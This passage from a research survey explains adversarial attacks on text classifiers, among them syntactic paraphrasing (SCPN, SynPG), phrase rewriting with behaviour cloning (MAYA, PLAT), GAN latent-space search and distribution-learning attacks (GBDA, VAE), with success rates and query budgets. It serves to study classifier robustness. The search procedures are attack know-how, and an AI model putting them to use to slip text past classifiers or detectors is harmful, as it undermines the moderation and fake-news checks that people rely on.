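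A template can also be too small for its sentence. One film review began "moody, heartbreaking, and filmed in a natural, unforced style". SCPN's version began "so he's filmed in a natural, unforced style", which drops "moody" and "heartbreaking", two of the words that carried the reviewer's opinion. Iyyer and colleagues list this among their successful adversarial examples. They suggest choosing templates by input length, which would address part of the problem.

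### How often the paraphrases fool a classifier

Crowd workers rated 100 filtered paraphrases from each system, all with a different template from the original sentence. They judged 62.3% of SCPN's to be grammatical paraphrases, 19.3% ungrammatical paraphrases and 18.3% not paraphrases. The figures for back-translation were 65.0%, 17.3% and 17.7%. Controlling the syntax therefore lowered quality only slightly, although nearly a fifth of each system's output did not keep the original meaning.

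Iyyer and colleagues then attacked two LSTM-based classifiers. One classified the sentiment of sentences from SST, and the other classified how the two sentences in a pair were related, as in SNLI, using the short, simple pairs in SICK. For each original, SCPN used ten templates drawn at random from the twenty, and back-translation supplied its ten most probable outputs. They counted an example as broken if the classifier labeled the original correctly but at least one paraphrase incorrectly.

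| | SCPN, SST | Back-translation, SST | SCPN, SICK | Back-translation, SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples broken | 41.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% | 20.4% |
| Successful rewrites judged valid | 77.1% | 68.1% | 77.7% | 81.0% |
| Examples broken after retraining | 31.4% | 20.0% | 19.8% | 11.2% |
| Test accuracy before retraining | 83.1% | 83.1% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Test accuracy after retraining | 83.0% | 82.3% | 82.7% | 82.0% |

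The percentages of broken examples are out of all held-out examples, including those the classifier already got wrong. With accuracy near 83%, SCPN's 41.8% on SST corresponds to an attack success rate of about 50%.

Three workers labelled each of 100 successful rewrites per system and dataset to measure validity. SCPN had higher validity on SST and back-translation on SICK, but with samples this small either difference may be due to chance. SCPN also broke far more examples than back-translation, and the differences in validity are much too small to cancel that lead.

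Retraining on SCPN's paraphrases made both classifiers more resistant without reducing their accuracy. Iyyer and colleagues used the same templates for retraining and testing, so the result shows resistance only to those structures. The retraining on replacement rules has the same limitation. Back-translated training data did not help on SST.

A later test on newer classifiers was less favourable to SCPN. Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, had people check 33 of SCPN's adversarial rewrites of SST sentences and found 51.5% valid. They also retrained five BERT-family classifiers on SCPN's output for up to five datasets. Accuracy on the original test sets fell in 19 of 23 cases, usually by a point or two, but for RoBERTa-large on SST it fell from 93.7% to 49.9%. Rewrites that no longer match their original label would lower accuracy in this way, because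 the classifier would learn wrong answers from them.

### In what sense the attack is blind

SCPN generates its paraphrases without any information from the victim classifier. The templates are fixed in advance, and a failed paraphrase has no effect on the next one. Moraffah and Liu therefore classify the attack as blind. Iyyer and colleagues mention using the classifier's response to choose templates as future work.

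However, the 41.8% applies to an attacker with ten attempts, who must submit the paraphrases and look at the labels to learn which one worked. The attack would succeed less often with a single unchecked paraphrase. Because the attacker relies on these labels, *Multi-granularity Textual Adversarial Attack with Behavior Cloning* (Chen, Su and Wei, 2021) compares SCPN with decision-based attacks.

### Learning syntax without paraphrase pairs

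SCPN needs millions of paraphrase pairs, which are hard to obtain for many languages and subjects. Huang and Chang (2021), in *Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs*, avoid them with a system called SynPG. It splits each training sentence into an unordered collection of its words, $\bar{x}$, and its parse without words, $p_x$. The model then learns to put the sentence back together by minimising

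$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid \bar{x},\, p_x,\, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

The loss is low when the model gives each correct next word a high probability. To paraphrase a sentence, the user supplies its words with a parse that has a different structure. As in SCPN, a separate parse generator expands a template into a full parse, and filters remove nonsensical results, though the minimum n-gram overlap is only 0.3.

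SynPG works because it removes the word order from the input sentence. When Huang and Chang trained a model on sentences with their words in order, it learned to copy its input and ignore the parse. Its output matched the target template 33.5% of the time, about as often as an unchanged copy of the original, while SynPG's output matched it 71.0% of the time. They also hid each word with a probability of 0.4 during training so that SynPG would learn to supply words that were not in the original.

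The same step discards part of the meaning. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words, so with the same target parse SynPG receives identical input for both. Huang and Chang accept that order affects meaning, but expect the model to infer a sensible order from its training sentences. This works when only one order is plausible, as with a person eating an apple, but not for flights, which can go either way.

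Crowd workers judged 44.3% of SynPG's outputs to be grammatical paraphrases, 32.0% ungrammatical paraphrases and 23.7% not paraphrases. Back-translation did better, with 63.6%, 22.4% and 14.0%. But SynPG produced a grammatical paraphrase with the requested structure 28.9% of the time, against 11.0% for back-translation. SCPN, which was trained on paired data, followed templates more reliably than SynPG, following them 83.9% of the time on ParaNMT-50M. SynPG narrowly overtook SCPN on one of four datasets, a collection of news sentences, after further training on unpaired sentences from that dataset.

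The choice of template can change the meaning here too. SynPG turned "she doesn't keep pictures from her childhood" into a question, "why doesn't she keep her pictures from childhood", and into a less certain statement, "perhaps she doesn't keep pictures from her childhood".

Huang and Chang presented SynPG as a defence, and Moraffah and Liu later used it as a blind attack. To test the defence, Huang and Chang added four SynPG paraphrases of each training example to the data for a sentiment classifier, then attacked the classifier with five SCPN candidates per sentence. The share of examples whose prediction changed fell from 46.7% to 39.6%, but accuracy on ordinary sentences also fell, from 91.9% to 88.9%. On two sentence-pair tasks, the attacks' success rate fell by more, and accuracy fell by 2.5 and 4 points.

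### Rewriting one phrase at a time

Chen and colleagues object that sentence-level attacks neglect small changes, while word-level attacks miss larger ones. Their attack, MAYA, rewrites constituents of any size, from a single word to the whole sentence, and uses the classifier's probabilities to decide which rewrite to keep. Each round has three stages:

1. **Generate.** A parser finds the constituents. Paraphrasing models rewrite each one longer than a word, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. MAYA discards results with more grammar errors than the original and prefers the paraphrase most similar to the original by its sentence vector. It also makes one candidate per word by replacing that word with a blank.
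2. **Verify.** MAYA submits all the candidates to the victim classifier. If any paraphrases change the label, it returns the one most similar to the original.
3. **Pick.** If none does, MAYA takes the candidate that most reduces the probability of the true label. A paraphrase becomes the starting sentence for the next round. If the candidate contains a blank, BERT first proposes ten words to fill it, MAYA removes antonyms of the original word, and it tries the rest. If none of these changes the label, the best of them competes with the best paraphrase to become the next starting sentence.

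Write $V$ for the complete candidates in a round, $y$ for the true label and $P_F(y \mid c)$ for the probability that the classifier gives this label to candidate $c$. The next starting sentence is

$$c^* = \arg\min_{c \in V} P_F(y \mid c).$$

Suppose a classifier assigns a review a 0.95 probability of being positive, and three rewrites reduce it to 0.90, 0.70 and 0.85. None changes the label, but MAYA keeps the 0.70 version and rewrites it further. The probabilities therefore affect which sentences MAYA generates next, even though the paraphrasing models do not use them.

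Chen and colleagues used three paraphrasing models: a commercial back-translation service, a style-transfer model and a model based on T5, a general text-to-text system. They mainly compared their results with those of word-level attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which takes its substitute words from BERT. The table gives success rates against BERT classifiers, with the average number of queries in brackets. SST-2 is the two-label version of SST, and MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs similar to SNLI.

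| Attack | SST-2 | MNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.4% (99) | 84.7% (96) | 88.7% (216) |
| BERT-Attack | 90.4% (81) | 82.1% (115) | 81.3% (181) |
| MAYA | 98.8% (71) | 91.7% (76) | 93.1% (203) |
| MAYA with a trained agent | 94.4% (18) | 85.4% (27) | 81.0% (42) |

MAYA's rewrites were also more fluent than those of the word-level attacks. On SST-2, MAYA's had a perplexity of 415, compared with 782 for TextFooler's and 687 for BERT-Attack's.

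However, most of this success does not come from paraphrasing. MAYA's success rate on SST-2 fell to 51.9% when Chen and colleagues allowed it to rewrite only phrases, and to 12.9% when it could rewrite only constituents labelled as sentences or clauses. In the same paper, SCPN reached 52.7% against the same kind of classifier by restructuring whole sentences. These results are consistent with syntactic changes being more effective than ordinary paraphrases, but they do not prove it, because MAYA keeps only the paraphrases most similar to the original.

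### An agent that imitates the search

Submitting every candidate in every round uses many queries, so Chen and colleagues trained an agent to predict which candidate MAYA would choose. The agent is a BERT model that takes the current sentence and one candidate and returns a score. It learns by behaviour cloning, which means copying an expert's decisions, in this case MAYA's.

The attacker trains the agent against a local classifier built with the same architecture as the victim, so the thousands of training queries never reach the victim. At each step, MAYA identifies the best candidate, and the agent learns to give it the highest score. But the next step starts from the candidate the agent chose, even if it chose badly, so the agent gets practice in the situations its own mistakes create.

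During the attack, the agent ranks the candidates without querying the victim model. If the top candidate is a paraphrase, the attacker submits only that one. This cut the average number of queries on SST-2 from 71 to 18. An untrained agent that scored candidates at random still succeeded 74.2% of the time, with 31 queries, so much of the success comes from the candidates themselves, and training adds the last 20 percentage points.

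The method assumes the attacker knows the victim's architecture. An agent trained on BERT did almost as well against RoBERTa, a related model, as one trained on RoBERTa (94.9% versus 95.2%). The gap was larger against an older LSTM classifier (92.9% versus 98.0%).

The agent also makes possible a decision-based version of the attack, which uses only the victim's labels. Only the step that fills blanks needs the victim's probabilities, and Chen and colleagues replace them with a guess by continuing from the candidate least similar to the original when no substitute changes the label. The decision-based attack succeeded against BERT on 94.9% of SST-2 sentences with 22 queries. A word-level attack that also used only labels succeeded on 81.8% and needed about 7,500 queries.

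An attack that compares probabilities is vulnerable to noise in them. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) describes a defence that randomises the classifier's internal vectors so that its probabilities vary. In one example, this made MAYA choose the last paraphrase in a list instead of the first, which was the most damaging.

### The dispute over context and constraints

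Lei, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*, criticize MAYA for paraphrasing each constituent without regard to the surrounding text and for placing no restrictions on the result, so that the rewrite can distort the original arbitrarily.

Their examples support the first criticism. A Yelp reviewer complained that "the quality of the food has really plummeted over the past year". MAYA changed the end of this to "has really last year was a big one for the fall". A model given only "plummeted over the past year" cannot fit its paraphrase to the preceding words "has really". Chen and colleagues had acknowledged that rewriting constituents separately can make a sentence inconsistent, which is why they added the grammar check.

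The second criticism goes too far. Chen and colleagues' earlier paper describes a grammar check, a preference for similar paraphrases and a limit of 8 to 12 modifications per text. Lei and colleagues also note that MAYA uses sentence vectors to preserve meaning. But Chen and colleagues do not describe a minimum similarity or any test of whether the true label survives, so MAYA can still accept the most similar of several bad paraphrases.

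PLAT, the attack that Lei and colleagues propose instead, removes a phrase and has a language model fill the gap from the words on either side. It then scores the replacement with several language models, each trained on texts from one class, and keeps it only if the model for the true label assigns it at least as high a probability as the models for the other labels do.

In a human evaluation of 100 successful attacks per system on Yelp reviews, PLAT's rewrites kept the original sentiment in 77.1% of cases and MAYA's in 53.5%. Judges also found PLAT's version more fluent in 45% of pairs and MAYA's in 26%. Chen and colleagues had reported much better results for MAYA on SST-2, where their annotators correctly labelled 84% of rewritten sentences, against 88% of originals. Text length may explain part of the difference, since the Yelp reviews averaged 130 words and the SST-2 sentences 21.

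The automatic grammar checks are harder to reconcile. Chen and colleagues found fewer grammar errors in MAYA's rewrites than in the originals. Lei and colleagues ran MAYA's published code, used the same checking tool, and counted 5.2 new errors per Yelp review, compared with 0.3 for PLAT.

PLAT's filter preserves the label but not necessarily the meaning. For example, PLAT changed "I love this place" to "I can't recommend Aptopia enough", which is still praise but names a place the reviewer never mentioned. For each attack compared, the judges found that fewer than 40% of the rewrites kept the original meaning.

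## Searching the latent space of a generative adversarial network

Paraphrase-based attacks rewrite a sentence and then discard the bad results. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) instead search a space that should contain few bad results. They train a generative adversarial network (GAN) on ordinary sentences, so that points in its latent space decode to sentences of the same kind. The attacker finds the point that corresponds to the original sentence and looks for the nearest point whose sentence the victim classifier labels differently.

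The method works on images as well as text. Many image attacks add faint noise that no real photograph would contain. Zhao, Dua and Singh object that a deployed classifier is unlikely to receive such inputs, and that the noise gives developers little insight into how the classifier decides. Their method dimmed the vertical stroke of a handwritten "5", producing a digit that a person could easily have written, and a digit classifier labeled it a "3".

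Natural images make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, and natural sentences a tiny part of all possible sequences of words. Researchers call this part the data manifold. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) mentions one explanation for why adversarial examples work, that they push the input off the manifold. Zhao, Dua and Singh want to keep their examples on it. They illustrate the difference with data points along a curve and a classifier whose boundary is a horizontal line. The nearest point across the line is directly above the original, but it is off the curve, so no real data look like it. Their method follows the curve until it crosses the line.

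### The generator, the critic and the inverter

A GAN consists of two neural networks that compete during training. The generator $G$ turns a vector of random numbers $z$ into a synthetic item, such as an image. The critic $C$ gives every item a score and learns to score real items higher than synthetic ones, while the generator learns to produce items that score well. Zhao, Dua and Singh use the Wasserstein version, which trains more stably than the original GAN:

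$$\min_{G} \max_{C}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}[C(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[C(G(z))]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, so the expression is the gap between the critic's average score for real items and its average score for synthetic ones. If the critic's score can change only so steeply between similar items, the largest possible gap equals the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. If each distribution were a pile of earth, this distance would be the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. The generator learns to make the distance small.

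The generator only converts vectors into items, so an attacker who starts with a sentence has no point to search around. Zhao, Dua and Singh therefore train a third network, the inverter $I$, to convert items into vectors. Its loss has two parts:

$$\min_{I}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\|G(I(x)) - x\| + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathcal{L}(z,\, I(G(z)))\big]$$

The first part measures how much a real item changes when the inverter converts it into a vector and the generator converts it back. The second part uses $\mathcal{L}$ to measure how much a random vector changes when the generator converts it into an item and the inverter converts it back. This part also encourages the inverter's vectors to follow a Gaussian distribution, like the random vectors on which the generator trained. The weight $\lambda$ is 1.

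With $F$ as the victim classifier, the natural adversarial example is

$$x^* = G(z^*), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z} \|\tilde z - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(G(\tilde z)) \neq F(x).$$

This definition doesn't require a candidate to keep the original sentence's meaning or true label. Ribeiro and colleagues reject a candidate whose translation score is too low, but this method relies only on distance in the latent space.

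### From images to sentences

Training a GAN involves adjusting the generator's weights using the gradient of the critic's score, which requires small changes in the weights to cause small changes in the output. Pixel values can change this way, but a text generator has to choose words. A small change in its weights either leaves a word the same or replaces it with another, so the critic's score provides no gradient for adjusting the weights.

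Zhao, Dua and Singh avoid this problem with the adversarially regularised autoencoder (ARAE), a model that Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders*, had recently introduced. Its GAN generates vectors called codes, and a separate decoder turns the codes into words. Training repeats three steps:

1. The encoder and decoder learn to convert a sentence into a code and back.
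2. The critic learns to distinguish the codes of real sentences from those the generator makes out of random noise.
3. The encoder and the generator both adjust until the critic can no longer distinguish the two.

Zhao, Kim and colleagues also tried a simpler model that had no generator and made the codes themselves Gaussian. It produced the same few sentences repeatedly, a failure called mode collapse. A language model trained on its sentences had a perplexity of 980 on real sentences, compared with 82 for one trained on ARAE's sentences.

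Each code has 300 numbers, and the Gaussian vector $z$ has 100. The inverter converts codes into Gaussian vectors. The first part of its loss compares codes because sentences cannot be subtracted from one another. To produce a candidate, the attacker encodes the original sentence, inverts the code to get $z' = I(x)$, adds a small random displacement, generates a new code from the result and decodes it into words.

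Zhao, Dua and Singh trained the system on SNLI sentences of up to ten words. Most of SNLI describes everyday scenes in photographs, so the latent space covers short, simple statements about people, animals and what they are doing. An attack on long reviews would need a different model.

### Growing and shrinking the search radius

Iterative stochastic search is the simpler of the two search methods. The attacker samples $N$ random displacements from $z'$ with lengths between 0 and $\Delta r$, decodes the resulting points and submits the sentences to the classifier. If no label changes, the attacker samples another $N$ displacements with lengths between $\Delta r$ and $2\Delta r$, and continues outwards in steps of $\Delta r$ until at least one sentence changes the label. If several do, the attacker keeps the one whose point is closest to $z'$. For text, $\Delta r$ is 0.01 and $N$ is 100.

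This search has no maximum radius, so it continues until the classifier gives some sentence a different label. A high success rate would therefore mean little unless the attacker also limited the distance. The search can also take many queries. Finding an adversary at a distance of 0.26, in the 26th ring, takes about 2,600, while MAYA needed an average of 76 on similar sentence pairs.

Hybrid shrinking search starts with a wide range and works inwards. If any samples flip the label, the distance of the closest one becomes the new outer radius, and the inner radius returns to zero. If none do, the inner radius moves halfway towards the outer one, so the next 100 samples fall in a narrower band. Once the band is narrower than $\Delta r$, the attacker steps inwards from the outer radius in rings of width $\Delta r$ and stops after a set number of consecutive rings with no label flips.

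In this example with invented numbers, the outer radius starts at 1.00 and the search stops after two empty rings.

| Round | Distances sampled | Closest flip | What the attacker does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1.00 | 0.60 | lowers the outer radius to 0.60 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.60 | 0.36 | lowers the outer radius to 0.36 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.36 | none | raises the inner radius to 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.18 to 0.36 | 0.30 | lowers the outer radius to 0.30 and resets the inner one to 0 |
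| 5 | 0 to 0.30 | none | raises the inner radius to 0.15 |
| 6–9 | upper half of the previous band each time | none | stops halving, as the band is now narrower than 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.290 to 0.300 | 0.294 | lowers the outer radius to 0.294 |
| 11 | 0.284 to 0.294 | none | steps inwards |
| 12 | 0.274 to 0.284 | none | stops and returns the flip at 0.294 |

The twelve rounds take 1,200 queries. The iterative search would take 3,000 queries to find a flip at 0.294, which is in its 30th ring. Zhao, Dua and Singh report that the hybrid search was about four times faster in practice and gave similar results.

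Both searches are decision-based. The attacker uses the labels to decide how far out to look, but not in which direction. In a space of 100 dimensions, 100 random samples cover very few of the possible directions, so either search can miss a closer adversary. The distance it finds is therefore an upper limit on the distance to the closest adversary.

### Latent distance as a measure of robustness

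A classifier is presumably harder to fool if its prediction changes only when the sentence moves far in the latent space. Zhao, Dua and Singh therefore propose the distance to the adversary, $\Delta z = \|z^* - z'\|$, as a measure of robustness. They tested it on SNLI, which labels pairs of sentences as entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. The attack changed only the second sentence, the hypothesis, and not the first, the premise.

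The simplest of the three victim classifiers averages word vectors, the second processes the sentence with an LSTM, and the third, a TreeLSTM, also uses the sentence's parse tree. The distances come from 1,260 test sentences. The last two columns come from a pilot study in which people judged adversaries for 20 sentence pairs, with four responses to each question.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Average distance | Share of inputs for which it had the largest distance | Judged grammatical | Judged similar to the original |
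|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word average | 62.0% | 0.12 | 15% | – | – |
| LSTM | 69.6% | 0.14 | 18% | 86% | 81% |
| TreeLSTM | 89.0% | 0.26 | 66% | 78% | 58% |

The search had to go further to change the predictions of more accurate classifiers. Zhao, Dua and Singh found the same pattern across 80 neural networks trained on handwritten digits. Measuring this distance only requires checking when a prediction changes, so a developer could use it to compare classifiers on unlabelled text. But the evidence for text comes from only three classifiers, and the distances for the two weaker ones are almost the same.

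The pattern also has an explanation that has little to do with robustness. Even a perfect classifier would have an adversary under this definition, because its label should change once the search reaches a sentence with a different true label. The distance to the adversary would then be the distance to that sentence. A poor classifier makes mistakes closer to the original, so its distance is shorter. The measure may therefore work as a substitute for accuracy, but a long distance doesn't show that the adversary is a real error.

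This also makes the attack least useful against the best classifiers. Participants in the pilot study judged 81% of the rewrites that fooled the LSTM to be similar to the original, but only 58% of those that fooled the TreeLSTM. These percentages are rough because the study used so few sentences. The question was also lenient, since two sentences can be similar without meaning the same thing.

The distances are hard to interpret. Two random points from a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions are typically about 14 apart. If the inverter's vectors follow that distribution, as its training encourages, the average distance between an adversary against the TreeLSTM and its original is less than 2% of that. All three distances are tiny by this standard, but the sentences can still change a great deal.

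### Whether nearby points have similar meanings

The method depends on the assumption that sentences close together in the latent space are close in meaning. Zhao, Dua and Singh give one adversary per classifier for each of two hypotheses. The first hypothesis has the premise "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling", and the second has the premise "The man walks among the large trees".

| Original hypothesis | Rewritten hypothesis | Classifier | Change in prediction |
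|---|---|---|---|
| The man is walking his dog. | The man is walking by the dog. | Word average | contradiction → entailment |
| The man is walking his dog. | The person is walking a dog. | LSTM | contradiction → entailment |
| The man is walking his dog. | A man is winning a race. | TreeLSTM | contradiction → neutral |
| The man is lost in the woods. | The man is lost at the woods. | Word average | contradiction → neutral |
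| The man is lost in the woods. | The man is crying in the woods. | LSTM | neutral → contradiction |
| The man is lost in the woods. | The man is lost in a bed. | TreeLSTM | neutral → contradiction |

Only "The person is walking a dog" and "The man is lost at the woods", which has an odd preposition, are close to being paraphrases. Winning a race is unrelated to walking a dog, and a man who is crying is not necessarily lost.

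An example whose meaning has changed can still be useful if its true label stays the same. A man who is grilling is presumably not winning a race either, so "contradiction" is still the natural answer and the TreeLSTM's "neutral" is a mistake. But a man walking among large trees is not lost in a bed, so the TreeLSTM was arguably right to change its answer to "contradiction" for that sentence. If the published table is correct, the word-average classifier's answer about the woods changed from wrong to right, since the true label was "neutral". This still qualifies as an adversary under the definition, which requires only a changed prediction.

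Other examples show how sentences change when the attacker moves through the latent space without trying to fool a classifier. "A man playing an electric guitar on stage" became "A man is playing an acoustic guitar", "A man is playing an accordion" and "A man is playing with an elephant". The pattern of a man playing stays the same while the details change. Zhao, Dua and Singh describe these rewrites as semantically close to the original, but most of them would fail the standard of Ribeiro and colleagues.

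The drift matters less when the attacker can check the output directly. Zhao, Dua and Singh also tested Google Translate, as of October 2017, by searching for English sentences with two verbs whose German translations had only one. Starting from people "sitting in a dim restaurant eating", they found "People sitting in a living room eating", for which the German translation omitted "eating". The new sentence describes a different scene from the starting sentence, but its translation is wrong regardless.

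### Why the training does not ensure it

Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Educating Text Autoencoders*, explain why nearby points can decode to unrelated sentences. They study the adversarial autoencoder, the model from which ARAE developed. Suppose that training has $n$ sentences $x_1, \dots, x_n$ to place at $n$ latent points, and let $E$ be the encoder that pairs them up. If the networks are powerful enough, the best reconstruction score that any decoder can reach,

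$$\max_{D}\ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_D(x_i \mid E(x_i)),$$

is the same for every one-to-one pairing. The model can place "the food was great" next to "the food was good" or next to a sentence about parking, and its score will be equally good. Real networks have limits that may favour some order, but the training objective does not ask for it.

Shen and colleagues checked this with strings of zeros and ones that formed five clear groups. The autoencoder reconstructed every string perfectly but mixed the groups together in its latent space. They then trained several models on short Yelp sentences. For each sentence, they found the ten others that needed the fewest word edits and measured what share of them were also among its nearest neighbours in the latent space. ARAE's share was below 1%, so they left it off their graph.

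One remedy is to delete random words from the input during training and make the model restore the full sentence. Sentences that share most of their words can then turn into the same damaged input, so the model restores them better if it places them close together in the latent space. This preserved 1.5 to 2 times as many neighbours as the ordinary adversarial autoencoder did.

Zhao, Kim and colleagues had reported more encouraging results for ARAE. They took 250 sentences, compared each with others at most five word edits away, and found that the codes were much more similar than in an autoencoder without the adversarial training. The two findings are compatible because a sentence's code can be close to those of similar sentences and just as close to those of many unrelated ones. An attacker who moves a short distance may reach any of them.

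Neither test is conclusive for the attack, because both count word edits, which don't measure meaning ("good" and "bad" are one edit apart), and both examine ARAE's codes, whereas the attack measures distance in the Gaussian space. Still, the results agree with the race and elephant examples.

A sentence may change before the search begins. Zhao, Kim and colleagues found that ARAE reproduced unaltered sentences less reliably than the plain autoencoder, with a reconstruction error of 2.19 against 1.06. The attack adds an inverter, which is another source of error. Zhao, Dua and Singh acknowledge that an inaccurate inverter starts the search in the wrong part of the latent space, and found that adjusting the vector it produces for each input improved the adversarial examples.

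### The objection and the defence

Ribeiro and colleagues object that GANs are hard to train to generate good text, and that sentences close together in the latent space are not guaranteed to have the same meaning. Sameer Singh co-wrote both papers, so the objections reflect a change of approach more than a dispute between rival groups.

Zhao, Dua and Singh had anticipated the second objection in the earlier paper. They acknowledge an "implicit assumption" that small displacements keep an item in its class while large ones may not. They argue that attacks that add noise to images have the same problem, since enough noise can make an image look like a different class. They also argue that items drift out of their class when a classifier needs large changes before it fails, which is why the size of the displacement can be used to evaluate classifiers.

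The comparison with images is only partly convincing. An attacker on images can reduce the noise until nobody notices it, and a given amount of noise means the same thing for every picture. In the latent space of a text model, a distance of 0.1 may change one word or the whole subject, depending on where the original lies. The other defence is better, but it applies to ranking classifiers by average distance, which can tolerate some drift. Someone who wants examples of a classifier's mistakes needs each sentence to keep its true label, and the method has no step that ensures this.

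### What became of GANs for text

Other researchers trained GANs to produce words directly and used reinforcement learning to get around the missing gradient, with the critic's score as the reward. According to *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), these models were unstable, suffered from mode collapse and generally did worse than ordinary language models, which learn by predicting the next word.

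Early reports made text GANs look better than they were. Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, point out that researchers often published only their best run's score, although results could depend heavily on the random starting weights. None of the GANs they tested was convincingly better than a conventional language model. Caccia and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, show that many papers measured the quality of the sentences but not their variety. A language model can also produce better but less varied sentences if it chooses probable words more often. When Caccia and colleagues compared quality and variety together, ordinary language models beat the GANs at every balance between the two. They were also easier to train and took less computation.

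ARAE avoids the missing gradient, but other difficulties remain. Its sentences were less fluent than those of an ordinary language model, with a perplexity of 44 against 19, and one of its samples reads "A man in a tie is sleeping and clapping on balloons". This weakens the claim that every candidate is natural. Zhao, Dua and Singh also had to balance the sizes of the generator, critic and inverter carefully to prevent collapse. They preferred GANs to variational autoencoders (VAEs) because GANs often make sharper images, a reason that does not apply to text, and they noted that a VAE could replace the GAN.

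The attack is now used mainly as a baseline. OpenAttack, a toolkit of attacks on text classifiers, includes a version that uses only the predicted labels and by default loads a GAN trained on SST. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) uses the toolkit to run it alongside TextFooler and SCPN. Newer systems still use a generator and an opponent but no longer train a text GAN. In *RADAR* (2026), which deals with fake news, a generator rewrites articles to fool a detector, and the detector gives written feedback instead of a numerical reward.

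Moraffah and Liu also use OpenAttack's version, with its pre-trained weights, as a baseline. Its rewrites were closer to the originals than paraphrases were, but not as close as those from their own VAE. They suspect that because GANs are unstable, a slight move in the latent space can drastically change a sentence's meaning. They did not test this, and a mismatch between the GAN's training data and the attacked texts could have had a similar effect.

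## Learning a distribution of adversarial sentences with a variational autoencoder

Moraffah and Liu's S2B2-Attack is a score-based, sentence-level, black-box attack. The attacker uses the classifier's probabilities to adjust a distribution over sentences until its samples tend to fool the classifier, rather than searching directly for one adversarial sentence. S2B2-Attack had the highest success rates in their tests.

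Two earlier attacks on text also learned distributions, but both needed the gradients of a classifier whose weights the attacker could read.

### Writing adversarial texts from scratch

In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020) train a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE) that can write adversarial texts without starting from an original. The model has an encoder and a decoder, and the decoder also receives the class that the text should express. They attack TextCNN, a small convolutional network that companies often use to classify text.

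During training, the model learns to reproduce real film reviews while making TextCNN assign the wrong label and fooling a set of discriminators. Each class has its own discriminator, which learns to tell real reviews of that class from generated ones. After training, the attacker draws a random latent vector, chooses a class and decodes them into a text. This takes about 0.014 seconds per text and needs no queries to the victim.

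When the autoencoder had been trained only to reproduce reviews, TextCNN mislabelled 10.3% of the autoencoder's new texts on Rotten Tomatoes and 20.1% on IMDB. After the full training, it mislabelled 90.2% and 93.9%. Ren and colleagues read 100 generated texts per setting and found about three quarters valid, meaning that a reader would assign them the class the attacker had chosen.

Without the discriminators, the success rate rose slightly, to just over 94% on both datasets, but validity fell to 15% and 12%. The easiest way to make a classifier label a supposedly positive review as negative is to include words like "bad", but these words can make the review negative, so that the classifier's label is correct.

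### A table of token probabilities

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, learn a separate distribution for each original text. Their attack, GBDA (gradient-based distributional attack), works on a table $\Theta$ with one row for each of the text's $n$ tokens and one column for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. The entries in row $i$ determine how likely each token is at position $i$:

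$$P(\text{token } j \text{ at position } i) = \frac{\exp(\Theta_{ij})}{\sum_{v=1}^{V} \exp(\Theta_{iv})}$$

At the start, the original token's entry is 12 or 15 and all other entries are 0. With a vocabulary of 50,000, this gives the original token a probability of about 76% or 98%, respectively.

The attacker wants to change the table so that its samples have a lower loss but, as with text GANs, the choice of separate tokens leaves no gradient to follow. GBDA gets around this with the Gumbel-softmax, which replaces the choice with a blend:

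$$\tilde\pi_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V} \exp\big((\Theta_{iv} + g_{iv})/T\big)}$$

Each $g_{ij}$ is a random number from a Gumbel distribution, and $T$ is a temperature. At a very low temperature, almost all the weight falls on one token, and the chance that a given token receives it equals that token's probability. At a higher temperature, the weights might be 80% on "good" and 20% on "fine", and the classifier receives the corresponding average of the two word vectors. This average changes smoothly with $\Theta$, so the attacker can backpropagate through the classifier to the table.

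Two penalties keep the text readable and close to the original. One rises when a language model assigns the wording a low probability, and the other rises when the text's BERTScore similarity to the original falls. After 100 updates, the attacker draws texts made of ordinary tokens and submits up to 100 of them to the classifier, stopping when one is misclassified.

With full access to BERT, GBDA cut BERT's accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 2.5%. Guo and colleagues also learned tables of token probabilities using a classifier built on GPT-2, then tested sentences sampled from them on BERT, using only the labels BERT returned. This reduced BERT's accuracy to 8.8%, with an average of 107 queries per text. An attacker can therefore use the weights of a different classifier if the victim's are unavailable.

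GBDA can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them. For a 43-token news item and GPT-2's vocabulary, the table has more than two million entries, although most successful attacks change only a few tokens. Some changes alter the facts. In one news item, the European Union's accession talks with Turkey became talks with Barcelona. In another example, "There is no assigned value" for pesticide in water became "There is varying assigned value", and the classifier no longer labelled it a contradiction of a sentence about official limits, which may well be correct.

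S2B2-Attack also learns a distribution for each text and penalises a low BERTScore. It replaces the table with a Gaussian distribution in the latent space of a VAE and estimates the gradient from queries.

### How a VAE arranges sentences

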